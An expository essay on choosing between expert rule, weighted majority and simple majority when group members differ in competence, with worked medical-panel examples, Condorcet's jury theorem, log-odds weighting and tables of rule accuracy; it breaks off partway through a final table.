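# Expert rule, weighted majority and simple majority: who should decide when competence is unequal

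## The decision problem and the three voting rules

When members of a group disagree about a question that has a right answer, the group needs a rule for turning their opinions into one decision. If some members are better judges than others, the choice of rule affects how often the group decides correctly. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have worked on this problem, on and off, since the eighteenth century. It arises on medical boards and juries, in firms and in elections, and it is more pressing when one adviser, perhaps an AI system, is right far more often than anyone else.

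A panel of five doctors must decide whether a patient has a certain disease. The senior doctor gets such cases right 80% of the time, and each of the other four 60% of the time. On this patient, the senior doctor and one colleague think the disease is present, while the other three think it is absent. If all votes count equally, the panel decides by three to two that the disease is absent. If the panel defers to the senior doctor, it decides that the disease is present. It could also give the senior doctor's vote more weight than the others without letting that vote alone decide every case, and then the decision depends on how much more weight it gets.

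### The two-option model

The standard model for such cases is "uncertain dichotomous choice". The group faces two options, exactly one of which is right. Before anyone votes, each option is equally likely to be right, and the two possible mistakes (treating a healthy patient, missing a sick one) are equally bad. Each member has a competence p, the probability of picking the right option, which is the same whichever option is right. Members vote for one option and cannot signal how sure they are. Finally, members' errors are independent, meaning that given which option is right, one member's error does not change the probability that another errs.

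Everyone in the model also has the same objectives, but people may differ in their ability to find the course of action that serves those objectives. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, give the example of a firm managed by the heads of production, marketing and personnel. If those three disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake, because none of them is pursuing a private interest.

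Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If one option starts out likelier than the other, or one mistake is worse, the group should require more than a bare majority before it goes against the favoured option. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the example of people who are wary of frequent constitutional amendments. Such people would require a larger majority to pass one, but would have no reason to change the voters' relative weights.

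The restriction to two options matters more. With three or more, "what the majority wants" becomes hard to define, and Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that an option which beats every rival in head-to-head majority votes is not always the one most likely to be best. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, since doctors who read the same blurred scan tend to make the same mistake even if they never speak to each other.

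### Three rules

Under simple majority rule, every vote counts equally and the option with more votes wins. Under weighted majority rule, each vote carries a fixed weight and the option with the greater total weight wins. Under the expert rule, the group always follows its most competent member.

Expert rule and simple majority are special cases of weighted majority. If every member has the same weight, weighted majority becomes simple majority. If the best member has more weight than all the others combined, it becomes the expert rule, because the others can't outvote that member even if they all agree. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, a paper on the "democratic" simple majority rule and the "elitist" expert rule, places the other weighted rules between these two.

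Weights matter only because they determine which coalitions can win, so many different sets of weights amount to the same rule. In a group of three with no ties, weighting members by competence produces one of two rules. If the largest weight exceeds the other two combined, the result is the expert rule. Otherwise any two members can outvote the third, which is simple majority. A small change in one person's competence can therefore change which rule is best for a small group. In Shapley and Grofman's example, three members have competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The best member alone is right 70% of the time and a simple majority 67.3%, so the group should follow the expert. If the weakest member's competence rises to 0.65, the majority's accuracy rises to 71.9% and simple majority becomes the better rule.

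Five members leave room for compromise. In the medical panel, suppose the senior doctor has three votes and each colleague has one. The senior doctor then prevails with the support of any one colleague, and loses only when all four disagree. The accuracy of each rule follows from adding up the cases in which it gives the right answer:

| Rule for the medical panel | How often the panel is right |
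|---|---|
| Simple majority | 75.2% |
| Expert rule | 80.0% |
| Weighted majority (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 80.5% |

The gap between the last two rows is small. The two rules differ only when all four junior doctors disagree with the senior one. The junior doctors are right in 2.6% of all cases in this way and wrong in 2.0%, so letting them overrule the senior doctor gains the panel about half a percentage point.

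### Condorcet's jury theorem

On these numbers, simple majority looks like a poor rule. The classic argument for it comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, whose *Essai* of 1785 applied probability theory to majority decisions. According to *Truth and Probability* (Block, 1998), Condorcet began with juries and the danger of condemning an innocent person, and later turned to political assemblies.

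In its modern form the theorem concerns N voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) who all have the same competence p and err independently. The probability that the majority is right is

P(N) = Σ C(N, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(N − h), summed over h from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, h) is the number of ways to choose which h of the N voters are the correct ones. If p is above one half, this probability rises with every pair of voters added and approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, it falls towards zero. At exactly one half, the group is a coin toss at any size.

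| Number of voters | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

When two voters join a group, they can change the outcome only if the existing vote was decided by a margin of one and both newcomers vote for the losing side. If the group starts with a single voter and everyone has p = 0.6, the newcomers correct a wrong decision when the first voter is wrong and they are both right, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 14.4%. They overturn a right decision with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 9.6%. The difference is 4.8 points, so three voters are right 64.8% of the time. For a group of any size, the ratio of corrected decisions to wrongly overturned ones is p to 1 − p. Here that ratio is 1.5, but when p is below one half it drops below 1, so each new pair makes the group less likely to be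 right.

A group therefore cannot rely on the theorem unless it knows whether its average competence is above or below one half. In *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, Goodin and Estlund infer competence from the split in the vote. If a vote splits 60 to 40 and the theorem's assumptions hold, average competence must be about 0.60 or about 0.40, but the count alone cannot show which.

A more basic difficulty for the medical panel is that the theorem assumes all members are equally competent. When competence varies, a larger majority can be less reliable than a smaller one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. If two of the junior doctors join the senior one and all three votes count equally, accuracy drops from 80% to 74.4%. Adding more junior doctors gradually raises accuracy, but a simple majority does better than the senior doctor alone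 only once the panel includes twelve junior doctors.

Condorcet knew that voters differ in competence. Block reports that he favoured smaller assemblies for societies where education and enlightenment were unequal, as they were in most societies at the time. Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, notes that one part of the work deals with complications such as voters with different chances of being right, members who influence one another, and bad faith. Condorcet's 28-page summary of that part is missing from the English translation that many students read, which may be one reason people remember little beyond his theorem about equally competent voters.

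### Odds and log-odds

The ratio p/(1 − p), which governed the gain from adding two voters, is the *odds* that a member is right. A doctor with a competence of 0.8 is right four times for every time they are wrong, so the odds are 4. The natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the *log-odds*, the most important number for weighted voting.

| Competence p | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
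| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

The weighted majority rule uses logarithms because odds multiply when independent opinions agree, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Before anyone speaks, the odds that the patient has the disease are even. The senior doctor's vote of "present" makes them 4 to 1, and a junior doctor's agreement multiplies that by 1.5, to 6 to 1. In log-odds, the junior doctor's agreement adds 0.41 to the senior doctor's 1.39, and a weighted vote adds up opinions in the same way.

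A member at 0.5 is only guessing and has log-odds of zero, so that vote carries no weight. Below 0.5 the log-odds are negative (−0.41 at p = 0.4), because a member who is usually wrong is still informative, and the group does best to count that vote for the other side. Log-odds also rise faster near certainty. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 adds about 1, while going from 0.8 to 0.99, a slightly smaller step in competence, adds more than 3. It would take twelve doctors at 0.6, all voting the same way, to outweigh one colleague at 0.99.

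Nitzan and Paroush, and separately Shapley, proved that log-odds are the best possible weights when the assumptions of the model hold. With those weights the split on the medical panel is no longer close to call: "present" has 1.39 + 0.41, or about 1.8, and "absent" has three times 0.41, or about 1.2. The panel should side with the senior doctor. Had all four juniors been on the other side, their total of about 1.6 would have beaten the senior doctor's 1.39, which is the same verdict that the 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 weights give. (Readers who check Shapley and Grofman's paper will find smaller figures there, because the values it labels "ln" are in fact logarithms to base ten. This changes no decision, since it shrinks every weight by the same factor.)

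### Which rule is more accurate, and which is best of all

One can ask which of two rules is right more often for a given group, or which of all possible rules is best. The literature on expert rule and simple majority often moves between these questions, which can have different answers.

On the medical panel the expert rule is more accurate than simple majority, but neither is the best rule available. Simple majority does better than the expert rule in a group of 101 voters, of whom 100 have a competence of 0.6 and one has 0.7. It is right about 98% of the time, and the expert rule only 70%. Simple majority is still not the best rule, because the better voter's log-odds are slightly more than twice anyone else's. When the vote splits 51 to 50 with that voter in the minority, the minority is a little more likely to be right, but siding with it in those cases would barely improve overall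 accuracy.

*Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) assumes that members' competences come from certain probability distributions and studies how likely each rule is to be the *optimal* one. The expert rule is optimal far more often than simple majority, and increasingly so as panels grow. This does not show that large panels should defer to their best member. Simple majority is optimal only if any bare majority, even one made up of the weakest members, should prevail over everyone else. Large groups with mixed abilities seldom meet that condition, but simple majority can still be very accurate in a group that narrowly misses it. The same caution applies to Sapir's *The optimality of the expert and majority rules under exponentially distributed competence*, which studies the same kind of probability for the two rules and a few in between.

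Simple majority and the expert rule are special cases of weighted majority, so a group that knows its members' competences and chooses its weights well can never do worse with weighted majority than with either of them. Any serious case for the two simpler rules must therefore rest on something the group does not know or on a flaw in the model.

### A fact to be right about

This arithmetic makes sense only if one of the options is objectively correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption of the whole approach. Logicians voting on whether an argument is valid are trying to establish a logical fact, and the doctors are trying to establish an empirical one. A parliament voting on health spending also needs facts about value, and whether such facts exist is disputed. In every case the correct answer must be independent of the vote, because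 otherwise voters would have nothing to be competent about.

Shapley and Grofman give three replies to the objection that competence is too vague to measure. Sometimes there is a clear record, as with multiple-choice exams or predictions of whether gold will rise the next day. Where there is no record, members can rate one another and the group can combine the ratings. Where there may be no correct choice, one can define the "correct" option as the one that an infinitely large electorate would choose by majority.

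The first reply is the strongest. The second replaces competence with a reputation for competence, which may not match it. The third keeps the mathematics usable, but it reduces an expert to someone who is good at guessing what the public thinks and makes a large enough majority right by definition. That would decide between experts and majorities in advance. The doctors' case does not need this reply, because whether the patient has the disease does not depend on how the panel votes.

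## The case for weighting votes by competence

The main argument for giving better judges more votes is the theorem that log-odds weights are the best possible when a group knows its members' competences and their errors are independent. Nitzan and Paroush published it in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman did so independently two years later.

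The theorem identifies the best of all possible rules and can be proved in a few lines. A rule assigns a decision to each pattern of votes. Five members can produce 32 different patterns, so a panel of five has more than four billion rules to choose from.

### Deriving the weights

Take any pattern of votes on whether a patient has a disease. Let A be the members who vote "present" and B the members who vote "absent". If the disease is present, everyone in A is right and everyone in B is wrong. Because errors are independent, the probability of seeing exactly these votes is a product with one factor for each member:

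P(votes | present) = Π p_i (over A) × Π (1 − p_i) (over B)

If the disease is absent, A is wrong and B is right:

P(votes | absent) = Π (1 − p_i) (over A) × Π p_i (over B)

Both options were equally likely before the vote. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then makes the odds that the disease is present equal to the ratio of these two likelihoods:

odds of "present" = Π p_i/(1 − p_i) (over A) ÷ Π p_i/(1 − p_i) (over B)

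Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln(odds of "present") = Σ ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)) (over A) − Σ ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)) (over B)

"Present" is the more likely option when this number is above zero, which happens when the members of A have the larger total log-odds. So a group that always picks the more likely option is taking a weighted majority vote with weights ln(p/(1 − p)). Because this rule picks the more likely option for every pattern of votes, any other rule has a lower chance of being right, unless it differs only when the two options are equally likely.

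Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, describe the result as a simple consequence of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about statistical tests. A test that decides between two hypotheses can give a false alarm or miss a real case. According to the lemma, if a test compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold, as the weighted vote does, then any other test with no more false alarms misses at least as many real cases.

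Engineers knew the mathematics before students of voting did. After proving their theorem, Shapley and Grofman learned that it was already familiar in pattern recognition and automata theory. The earlier works they cite include a 1961 thesis on making digital systems reliable through redundancy. Machine-learning researchers call the same rule the naive Bayes classifier.

### Two senior doctors and three juniors

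Shapley and Grofman illustrate the theorem with a group of five whose competences are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. They could be two senior doctors and three juniors. Each senior has a log-odds weight of 2.20 and each junior 0.41. The seniors' combined weight is 4.39 and the juniors' is 1.22, so the seniors decide whenever they agree. When they disagree, their votes cancel and the majority of the juniors decides.

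Suppose one senior and one junior vote "present" while the other senior and the other two juniors vote "absent". These votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.00864 if the disease is present, and 0.01296 if it is absent. The odds are 3 to 2 that it is absent. Those are also the odds that a single junior is right, because the two seniors' votes cancel out, as do two of the juniors' votes, which leaves one junior's vote for "absent".

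The two seniors are both right 81% of the time, both wrong 1% of the time, and disagree the remaining 18%. Under the expert rule, the panel always follows the same senior, who is right in the 81% and in half of the 18%, for a total of 90%. With log-odds weights, the juniors decide the cases where the seniors disagree, and a majority of the three juniors is right 64.8% of the time. That is well below a senior's overall 90%, but each senior is right in only half of these cases, so letting the juniors decide them raises the panel's accuracy to 92.7%.

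Simple majority gives the same decision as the weighted vote unless all three juniors vote together against both seniors. The juniors do this wrongly in 5.2% of all cases and rightly in 0.2%. Equal votes therefore lower the panel's accuracy by five percentage points to 87.7%, which is below that of one senior alone.

Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir (2008), in *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules*, list the weighted majority rules that a committee of five can use. Leaving ties aside, and never giving a less competent member more weight than a more competent one, there are only seven. Applied to the two seniors and three juniors, they perform as follows:

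| Weights, seniors first | How the rule works | How often the panel is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | Juniors break ties between the seniors | 92.7% |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | One senior and one junior have extra weight | 92.2% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | One senior has two votes, one junior has none | 91.8% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | Simple majority of the seniors and one junior | 91.8% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | One senior prevails unless all others disagree | 91.4% |
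| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Expert rule | 90.0% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Simple majority | 87.7% |

All five intermediate rules beat both the expert rule and simple majority, so this panel would gain from weighting even if it got the weights somewhat wrong. Most of the gain over the expert rule comes from having any tie-breaker, since one junior is enough to reach 91.8% and the other two add less than a percentage point.

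### What a weight depends on

A member's log-odds weight depends only on that member's own competence, regardless of who else is on the panel or how many members it has. Shapley and Grofman call this result "quite counterintuitive". A member's influence, however, also depends on the other members' competence. If one of the two seniors improved from 0.9 to 0.99, that doctor's weight would rise to 4.60, more than everyone else's combined. The juniors' weights would stay the same, but their votes could no longer affect any decision.

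This makes log-odds weights convenient. A hospital could work out each doctor's weight once and use it on every panel. Members who know their own competence could even weight themselves. In *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, Strnad (2025) studies organisations that run largely on computer code and give members one vote for each tradable token they hold. Strnad finds that partial abstention, in which voters cast only some of their votes, does well compared with handing votes to somebody else.

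The medical panel shows why that might be. If each doctor holds 100 votes, a senior can cast all 100 and a junior 18, which reproduces the log-odds weights without anyone rating a colleague. If the juniors instead give all their votes to one senior, the panel returns to the expert rule and loses its tie-breakers. The weak point is that Strnad's analysis assumes voters can accurately work out how likely they are to be right, an assumption Strnad describes as very strong.

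The optimal weights are hard to use in practice. A member's weight grows without limit as their competence approaches 1, and a member who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, which reverses their vote. An electorate is unlikely to accept negative weights. Reversal would also be unstable, because people who found out about it could start voting the other way. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, considers the optimal weights problematic in real life because of such reversals, and uses weights between one vote and a fixed maximum. This makes the group somewhat less accurate, because members who are usually wrong then pull it in the wrong direction.

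On the panel of five, weights of 2 and 1 produce the same decisions as 2.20 and 0.41. Shapley and Grofman show that 0.26 and 0.16 would too, as would 0.47 and 0.02. If the seniors have equal weights, each senior's weight only has to be more than one and a half times a junior's. Unlike these alternatives, log-odds weights remain correct when the group changes. If two more juniors joined the panel, weights of 2 and 1 would allow the five juniors to outvote the two seniors by five to four, even though the odds in favour of the seniors would be better than 10 to 1.

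Optimal weights also leave members who share the group's goal with no reason to vote against their own opinion, as *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) shows. Equal votes can give them a reason. In one of the paper's examples, two members are right two times in three and the third is always right. If all three vote as they think, a simple majority is right eight times in nine. If the two weaker members agree always to vote on opposite sides, the third member decides and the group never errs, so their agreement has the same effect as weighting the votes by competence.

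### Unequal starting odds and unequal costs

The derivation so far assumed that both options start out equally likely and that both mistakes are equally bad. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, drop both assumptions. Let α be the probability, before anyone votes, that the disease is present. Let b₁ be how much better the right decision is than the wrong one if the disease is present, and b₀ the same difference if it is absent. The panel does best to choose "present" when

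Σ w_i (over A) − Σ w_i (over B) + ln(α/(1 − α)) + ln(b₁/b₀) > 0,

where w_i is the same log-odds weight as before. Starting odds and costs enter as two constants, and the weights stay as they were.

Suppose one in ten of the patients seen by the two seniors and three juniors has the disease. The first constant is then ln(1/9), or −2.20, which has the same effect as a third senior who always votes "absent". The juniors' votes can no longer change the decision. When the seniors split, the decision is "absent" even if all three juniors vote "present", because their combined weight is only 1.22.

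Suppose also that missing the disease is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. The second constant adds 1.39, which leaves a net −0.81. The juniors can again tip a split between the seniors, but only if all three vote "present". If missing the disease is nine times as bad, the two constants cancel and the panel returns to its original rule.

The constants can also be larger than all the weights combined. Nitzan and Paroush note that the decision maker should then not consult anyone. With equal costs, this happens for this panel when fewer than about one patient in 274 has the disease. "Absent" would then be more likely even if all five doctors voted "present".

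When all members are equally competent, the constants become a required lead in votes. If each member is right with probability 0.6 and one patient in ten has the disease, 2.20 divided by 0.41 is 5.4, so "present" must lead by at least six votes. In a group of 12, that means 9 to 3. In a group of 101, where the lead is always an odd number, 54 to 47 is enough. A fixed proportion, such as two thirds, would therefore be far too strict for the larger group, at least as long as errors are independent.

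Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, shows that people who disagree about how bad each mistake is can still agree on the weights. Dietrich requires only that if one set of votes leads the group to choose an option, any set that makes the option at least as probable must also lead the group to choose it. Checking this condition doesn't require knowing how probable each option was before the vote or how bad each mistake would be. With independent votes, every rule that meets it is a weighted vote of the kind derived above, with only the threshold left open. Two doctors who disagree about the harm of a missed diagnosis may therefore want different thresholds, but neither has a reason to object to the other's weight.

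A member's competence may depend on which option is right. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich mention a juror with great faith in human nature, who recognises innocent defendants more reliably than guilty ones, and a physician who relies on a test that over-diagnoses. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan extended the theorem to such cases in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997). The weight of each vote then depends on how much more often the member casts it when it is correct than when it is mistaken.

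Suppose a physician detects 95% of sick patients but clears only 60% of healthy ones. A vote of "present" multiplies the odds of disease by about 2.4, because the physician says "present" for 95% of the sick and 40% of the healthy. A vote of "absent" divides the odds by 12, because the physician says "absent" for 60% of the healthy and only 5% of the sick. The rule is still a weighted vote, in which the physician has a weight of 1.67 in either direction and the panel subtracts a constant 0.81 to correct for the tendency to over-diagnose.

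In this wider model, a member who is wrong more than half the time no longer necessarily deserves a vote that counts in reverse. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a member who rejects two thirds of good proposals and accepts a quarter of bad ones. If three proposals in four are good, this member is wrong 56% of the time. But the member accepts a third of the good proposals and only a quarter of the bad ones, so acceptance is still a sign of quality and the vote deserves a small positive weight.

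### How often the optimal rule is wrong

The best rule for a weak group may still be a poor one. For five members, anyone can find the error rate by adding up the cases, but a hundred members can produce about 10³⁰ patterns of votes. Berend and Kontorovich give a formula that bounds the error for a group of any size. It uses a quantity they call the *committee potential*:

Φ = Σ (p_i − ½) · ln(p_i/(1 − p_i))

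The right option wins if it attracts more than half of the total weight. The potential is the average amount by which its weight exceeds half. On the panel of two seniors and three juniors, the total weight is 5.6, so the right option needs more than 2.8. It attracts 4.7 on average, and the potential is about 1.88.

Berend and Kontorovich prove that the optimal rule's probability of error is at most e^(−Φ/2) and at least 3/(4[1 + e^(2Φ + 4√Φ)]). For this panel the true figure is 7.3% and the limits are 39% and 0.007%, which are too far apart to help in judging a particular small panel. *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (Kontorovich and Avital, 2024) gives tighter limits of 16.9% and 3.4%. The upper limit is also easy to calculate. It starts at 50%, the error rate of a coin toss, and is multiplied by 2√(p(1 − p)) for each member, which is 0.6 for a senior and 0.98 for a junior.

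The potential is more useful for seeing what makes a large group reliable. A senior's weight is about five times a junior's, but adding one senior raises the potential as much as adding about 22 juniors, because seniors have more weight and also put it on the right option more often.

Berend and Kontorovich's limits also imply that the error vanishes as a group grows only if the potential grows without bound. It does if every new member is better than chance by at least some fixed amount. But suppose a group recruits its best people first, and each recruit's advantage over a coin toss is smaller than the last, falling from 1/10 to 1/20, 1/30 and so on. The potential then levels off below 0.07, and the group will be wrong more than 17% of the time, however many such people it recruits and whatever rule it uses.

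### Competence that nobody knows exactly

The theorem gives the best weights for any given set of competences, provided that errors are independent. It therefore sets an upper limit on how accurate any rule can be with the same votes. In practice, no one knows that a doctor's competence is 0.9. The theorem is still true in that case, but it provides no way to find the competences and doesn't guarantee that weights based on guesses will do better than equal votes. Berend and Kontorovich point out that when a group has to estimate competence from past performance, no single rule is best for every set of true competences.

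Exact knowledge of competence is often unnecessary, though, because many sets of weights give the same rule. If the panel correctly rates the juniors at 0.6 and gives both seniors the same rating, any rating for the seniors above about 0.65 produces the best rule. If it rates one senior at 0.94 and the other correctly at 0.9, it gets the 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 rule, whose accuracy of 91.4% is still better than that of following one senior or using simple majority. Equal votes also depend on a judgement about competence, since they are the best weights only if the members are equally competent, or nearly so. On this panel, that assumption lowers accuracy by five points.

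Larger mistakes can reduce accuracy much more. Suppose the panel wrongly believes that one of the juniors is right 99% of the time. That junior then wins with the support of any one colleague, and the panel's accuracy falls to 71.6%, some 16 points below simple majority. This loss is larger than the gain from correct weights, which would have put the panel only five points above simple majority.

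One response, used in Dietrich's model, is to ask members how probable they think each option is and add up the log-odds of their reports. A doctor who is 90% sure adds 2.20, and one who is 55% sure adds 0.20. Under independence and one further assumption, the group needs no competence figures. But the method works only if people who claim to be 90% sure are right about 90% of the time, so an overconfident junior could do the same damage as an overrated one.

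Another response is to limit how much any one person can count. Because members' reliability is unknown, *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) bases weights on their performance in an assessment and keeps each person's influence within bounds. A limit of two votes per person would have prevented most of the harm to the panel. With two votes each for the seniors and the overrated junior, the panel would be right 91.8% of the time.

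## The case for following the single most competent member

The expert rule only requires a group to know who its most competent member is, which it may know even if it cannot put a number on anyone's competence. The rule also saves time, because nobody else has to vote. But it ignores every other member's opinion, and how much the group loses by this depends on how far the best member is ahead of the rest.

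### When nobody else's vote should count

If errors are independent, the most accurate rule gives each member a log-odds weight. The best member should therefore decide alone if that one weight exceeds everyone else's combined. Nitzan and Paroush state this as a corollary of their theorem. If member 1 is the best, the condition is

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) > Σ ln(p_j/(1 − p_j)), summed over all the other members j.

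Without the logarithms, it says that the best member's odds must exceed the product of everyone else's odds.

The condition describes the case least favourable to the expert, in which all the others disagree. If the expert is more likely to be right even then, the group should never overrule the expert, because in any other split of the votes at least one colleague who is better than chance agrees with the expert. If the expert is more likely to be wrong, the group should side with a unanimous opposition, so the expert rule is no longer the best one.

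A panel has one doctor with a competence of 0.9 and two colleagues with a competence of 0.7 each. The doctor's odds of being right are 9, and the colleagues' odds are 7/3 each, which multiply to about 5.4. Because 9 is greater than 5.4, the panel should always follow the doctor. It is then right 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% under simple majority. If the colleagues' competence is 0.8 instead, their odds are 4 each, which multiply to 16. The panel should then follow the colleagues whenever they agree, and simple majority is right 92.8% of the time.

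In a group of two, the less competent member can never outweigh the other, so it takes at least two weaker colleagues to change the stronger member's decision. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, prove that adding two people to a group that uses simple majority makes it more accurate if their combined log-odds exceed those of its best existing member. Two newcomers with competences of 0.6 and 0.65 meet this condition in a group whose members are all at 0.7, even though they lower the group's average competence.

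Nitzan and Paroush's condition also covers options that are not equally likely at the start. Suppose "absent" is twice as likely as "present" before the doctors at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 vote. If the best doctor says "present" and both colleagues say "absent", the starting odds double the colleagues' combined odds from 5.4 to 10.9. That is more than the best doctor's 9, so the panel should overrule that doctor. The same reasoning applies when one kind of error is more serious than the other, so an expert who should decide alone on evenly balanced cases may not deserve to on others.

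The average competence of the other members is not enough to determine whether a group should follow its best member. *Some Peculiarities of Group Decision Making in Teams* (Karotkin and Nitzan, 1993) compares a panel with competences of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7 to one with competences of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.8. In both panels, the two weaker members average 0.8 and the best member's odds of being right are 19 to 1. The weaker members' odds multiply to 21 in the first panel, which is more than 19, so simple majority is best. In the second panel they multiply to only 16, so the expert rule is best.

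Karotkin and Nitzan also show that adding a weak member can give stronger ones influence. On a panel with competences of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.8, the two members at 0.8 have no influence, because their combined odds of 16 fall short of the expert's 19. Adding a member at 0.6 raises the combined odds to 24, so the three together can overrule the expert.

### Better than a majority vote, but not the best rule

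A panel of three has only two rules to choose from (ignoring ties), the expert rule and simple majority, so if the expert rule beats simple majority, it is the best rule. Larger panels can also use weighted majority rules that fall between these two, so the expert rule can be much better than simple majority without being the best.

Suppose a senior doctor sits with four juniors who each have a 0.6 probability of being right. Under simple majority, the juniors outvote the senior when at least three of them disagree. This happens 17.9% of the time when the senior is right and 47.5% of the time when the senior is wrong. The expert rule is therefore more accurate than simple majority if the senior's odds of being right exceed 47.5/17.9, or 2.65, which corresponds to a competence of about 0.726. It is the best of all rules only if those odds exceed 1.5⁴, or 5.06, which corresponds to a competence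 of about 0.835.

| Senior doctor's competence | Expert rule | Senior prevails unless all four object | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 65.0% | 67.9% | 70.0% |
| 0.70 | 70.0% | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| 0.75 | 75.0% | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| 0.80 | 80.0% | 80.5% | 75.2% |
| 0.85 | 85.0% | 84.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.90 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 78.6% |

When the senior doctor's competence is between 0.692 and 0.835, the panel does best to follow the senior unless all four juniors object. If the panel can choose only between the expert rule and simple majority, it should follow the senior from 0.726 upwards, although the expert rule is not the best of all possible rules until 0.835.

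The two thresholds move apart as the panel grows:

| Number of colleagues at 0.6 | Expert rule beats simple majority above | Expert rule is the best rule above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| 4 | 0.726 | 0.835 |
| 10 | 0.792 | 0.983 |
| 20 | 0.856 | 0.9997 |

With twenty juniors, a senior doctor who is right 90% of the time is still more accurate alone than a simple majority of all 21, which is right 86.1% of the time. But accuracy rises to 92.3% if the panel follows the senior except when at least thirteen juniors disagree. So in a large panel, it can be best to give an expert far more influence than anyone else without letting them decide alone.

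Simple majority does badly when the expert rule is the best rule. Berend and colleagues worked out every order in which the seven rules for a panel of five can rank. Whenever the expert rule comes first, simple majority comes last or next to last. One of their panels has competences of 0.95, 0.72, 0.67, 0.63 and 0.61. That panel is right 95% of the time if it follows its best member, compared with 86.6% if it uses simple majority.

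In such cases, the second-best rule is to follow the most competent member unless everyone else objects. Karotkin and Nitzan prove this for panels of any size. In the example, this rule is right 94.7% of the time. Like the expert rule, it requires the group to know only who is most competent, and it can be more accurate than the expert rule when the expert rule is not optimal.

The expert rule can also be the worst choice. According to Karotkin's *Inferiority of restricted majority decision rules*, the least accurate weighted rule is always an equal vote among some number of the most competent members. That number can be one, which gives the expert rule. If five doctors are each right 70% of the time, following one of them gives 70% accuracy, while simple majority gives 83.7%. On the medical panel whose senior doctor is right 80% of the time, the worst rule is an equal vote between the senior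 and two juniors, at 74.4%. A hospital that compromises between one expert and the whole panel by appointing a small committee with equal votes may therefore do worse than with either.

### Knowing only the ranking

These examples use hand-picked competences. To find out how often the condition for the expert rule holds more generally, Nitzan and Paroush, and later Berend, Harmse and Sapir, treated competence as random. In their model, each member's competence is drawn independently from the same probability distribution between ½ and 1. The group knows how its members rank but not how competent they are. One can then calculate the probability that the expert rule is the best rule given the members' true competences.

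The simplest assumption is that competence is uniformly distributed between ½ and 1. For three members, the expert rule is then optimal with probability 0.68 and simple majority with probability 0.32. For five members, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.02.

Sapir assumed instead that log-odds follow an exponential distribution, so that many members are slightly better than chance and a few are very good. Berend and Sapir, in *Between the expert and majority rules*, set the results for five members beside those that Nitzan and Paroush had obtained by simulation for uniform competence:

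| Weights, best member first | How the rule works | Probability of being optimal, uniform competence | Probability of being optimal, exponential log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | Best member prevails unless the next three all object | 0.229 | 0.208 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Expert rule | 0.199 | 0.312 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | Best member needs the second, the third, or both of the others | 0.194 | 0.157 |
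| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | Simple majority of the top three | 0.175 | 0.157 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Best member prevails unless all four others object | 0.107 | 0.104 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | Top two prevail together, the others break their ties | 0.074 | 0.052 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Simple majority | 0.022 | 0.010 |

Simple majority is the least likely of the seven rules to be optimal under both distributions. Whether the expert rule is the most likely depends on the distribution. But even when competence is uniformly distributed, the best rule for more than half of all panels is either the expert rule or one under which the best member loses only if the next three most competent members, or all four colleagues, vote the other way.

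Berend and Sapir went on to vary the distribution in *Expert Rule Versus Majority Rule Under Partial Information, II* (2002). They gave competence x the density

2α(2x − 1)^(α − 1), for x between ½ and 1,

where α is any positive number. With α = 1 the distribution is uniform. A small α means that most members barely beat a coin toss, and a large α that most are nearly always right. Average competence is ½ + α/(2(α + 1)). Each cell of the table gives the probability that the expert rule is optimal, followed by the probability for simple majority:

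| α | Average competence | 3 members | 5 members | 7 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.74 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.00 |
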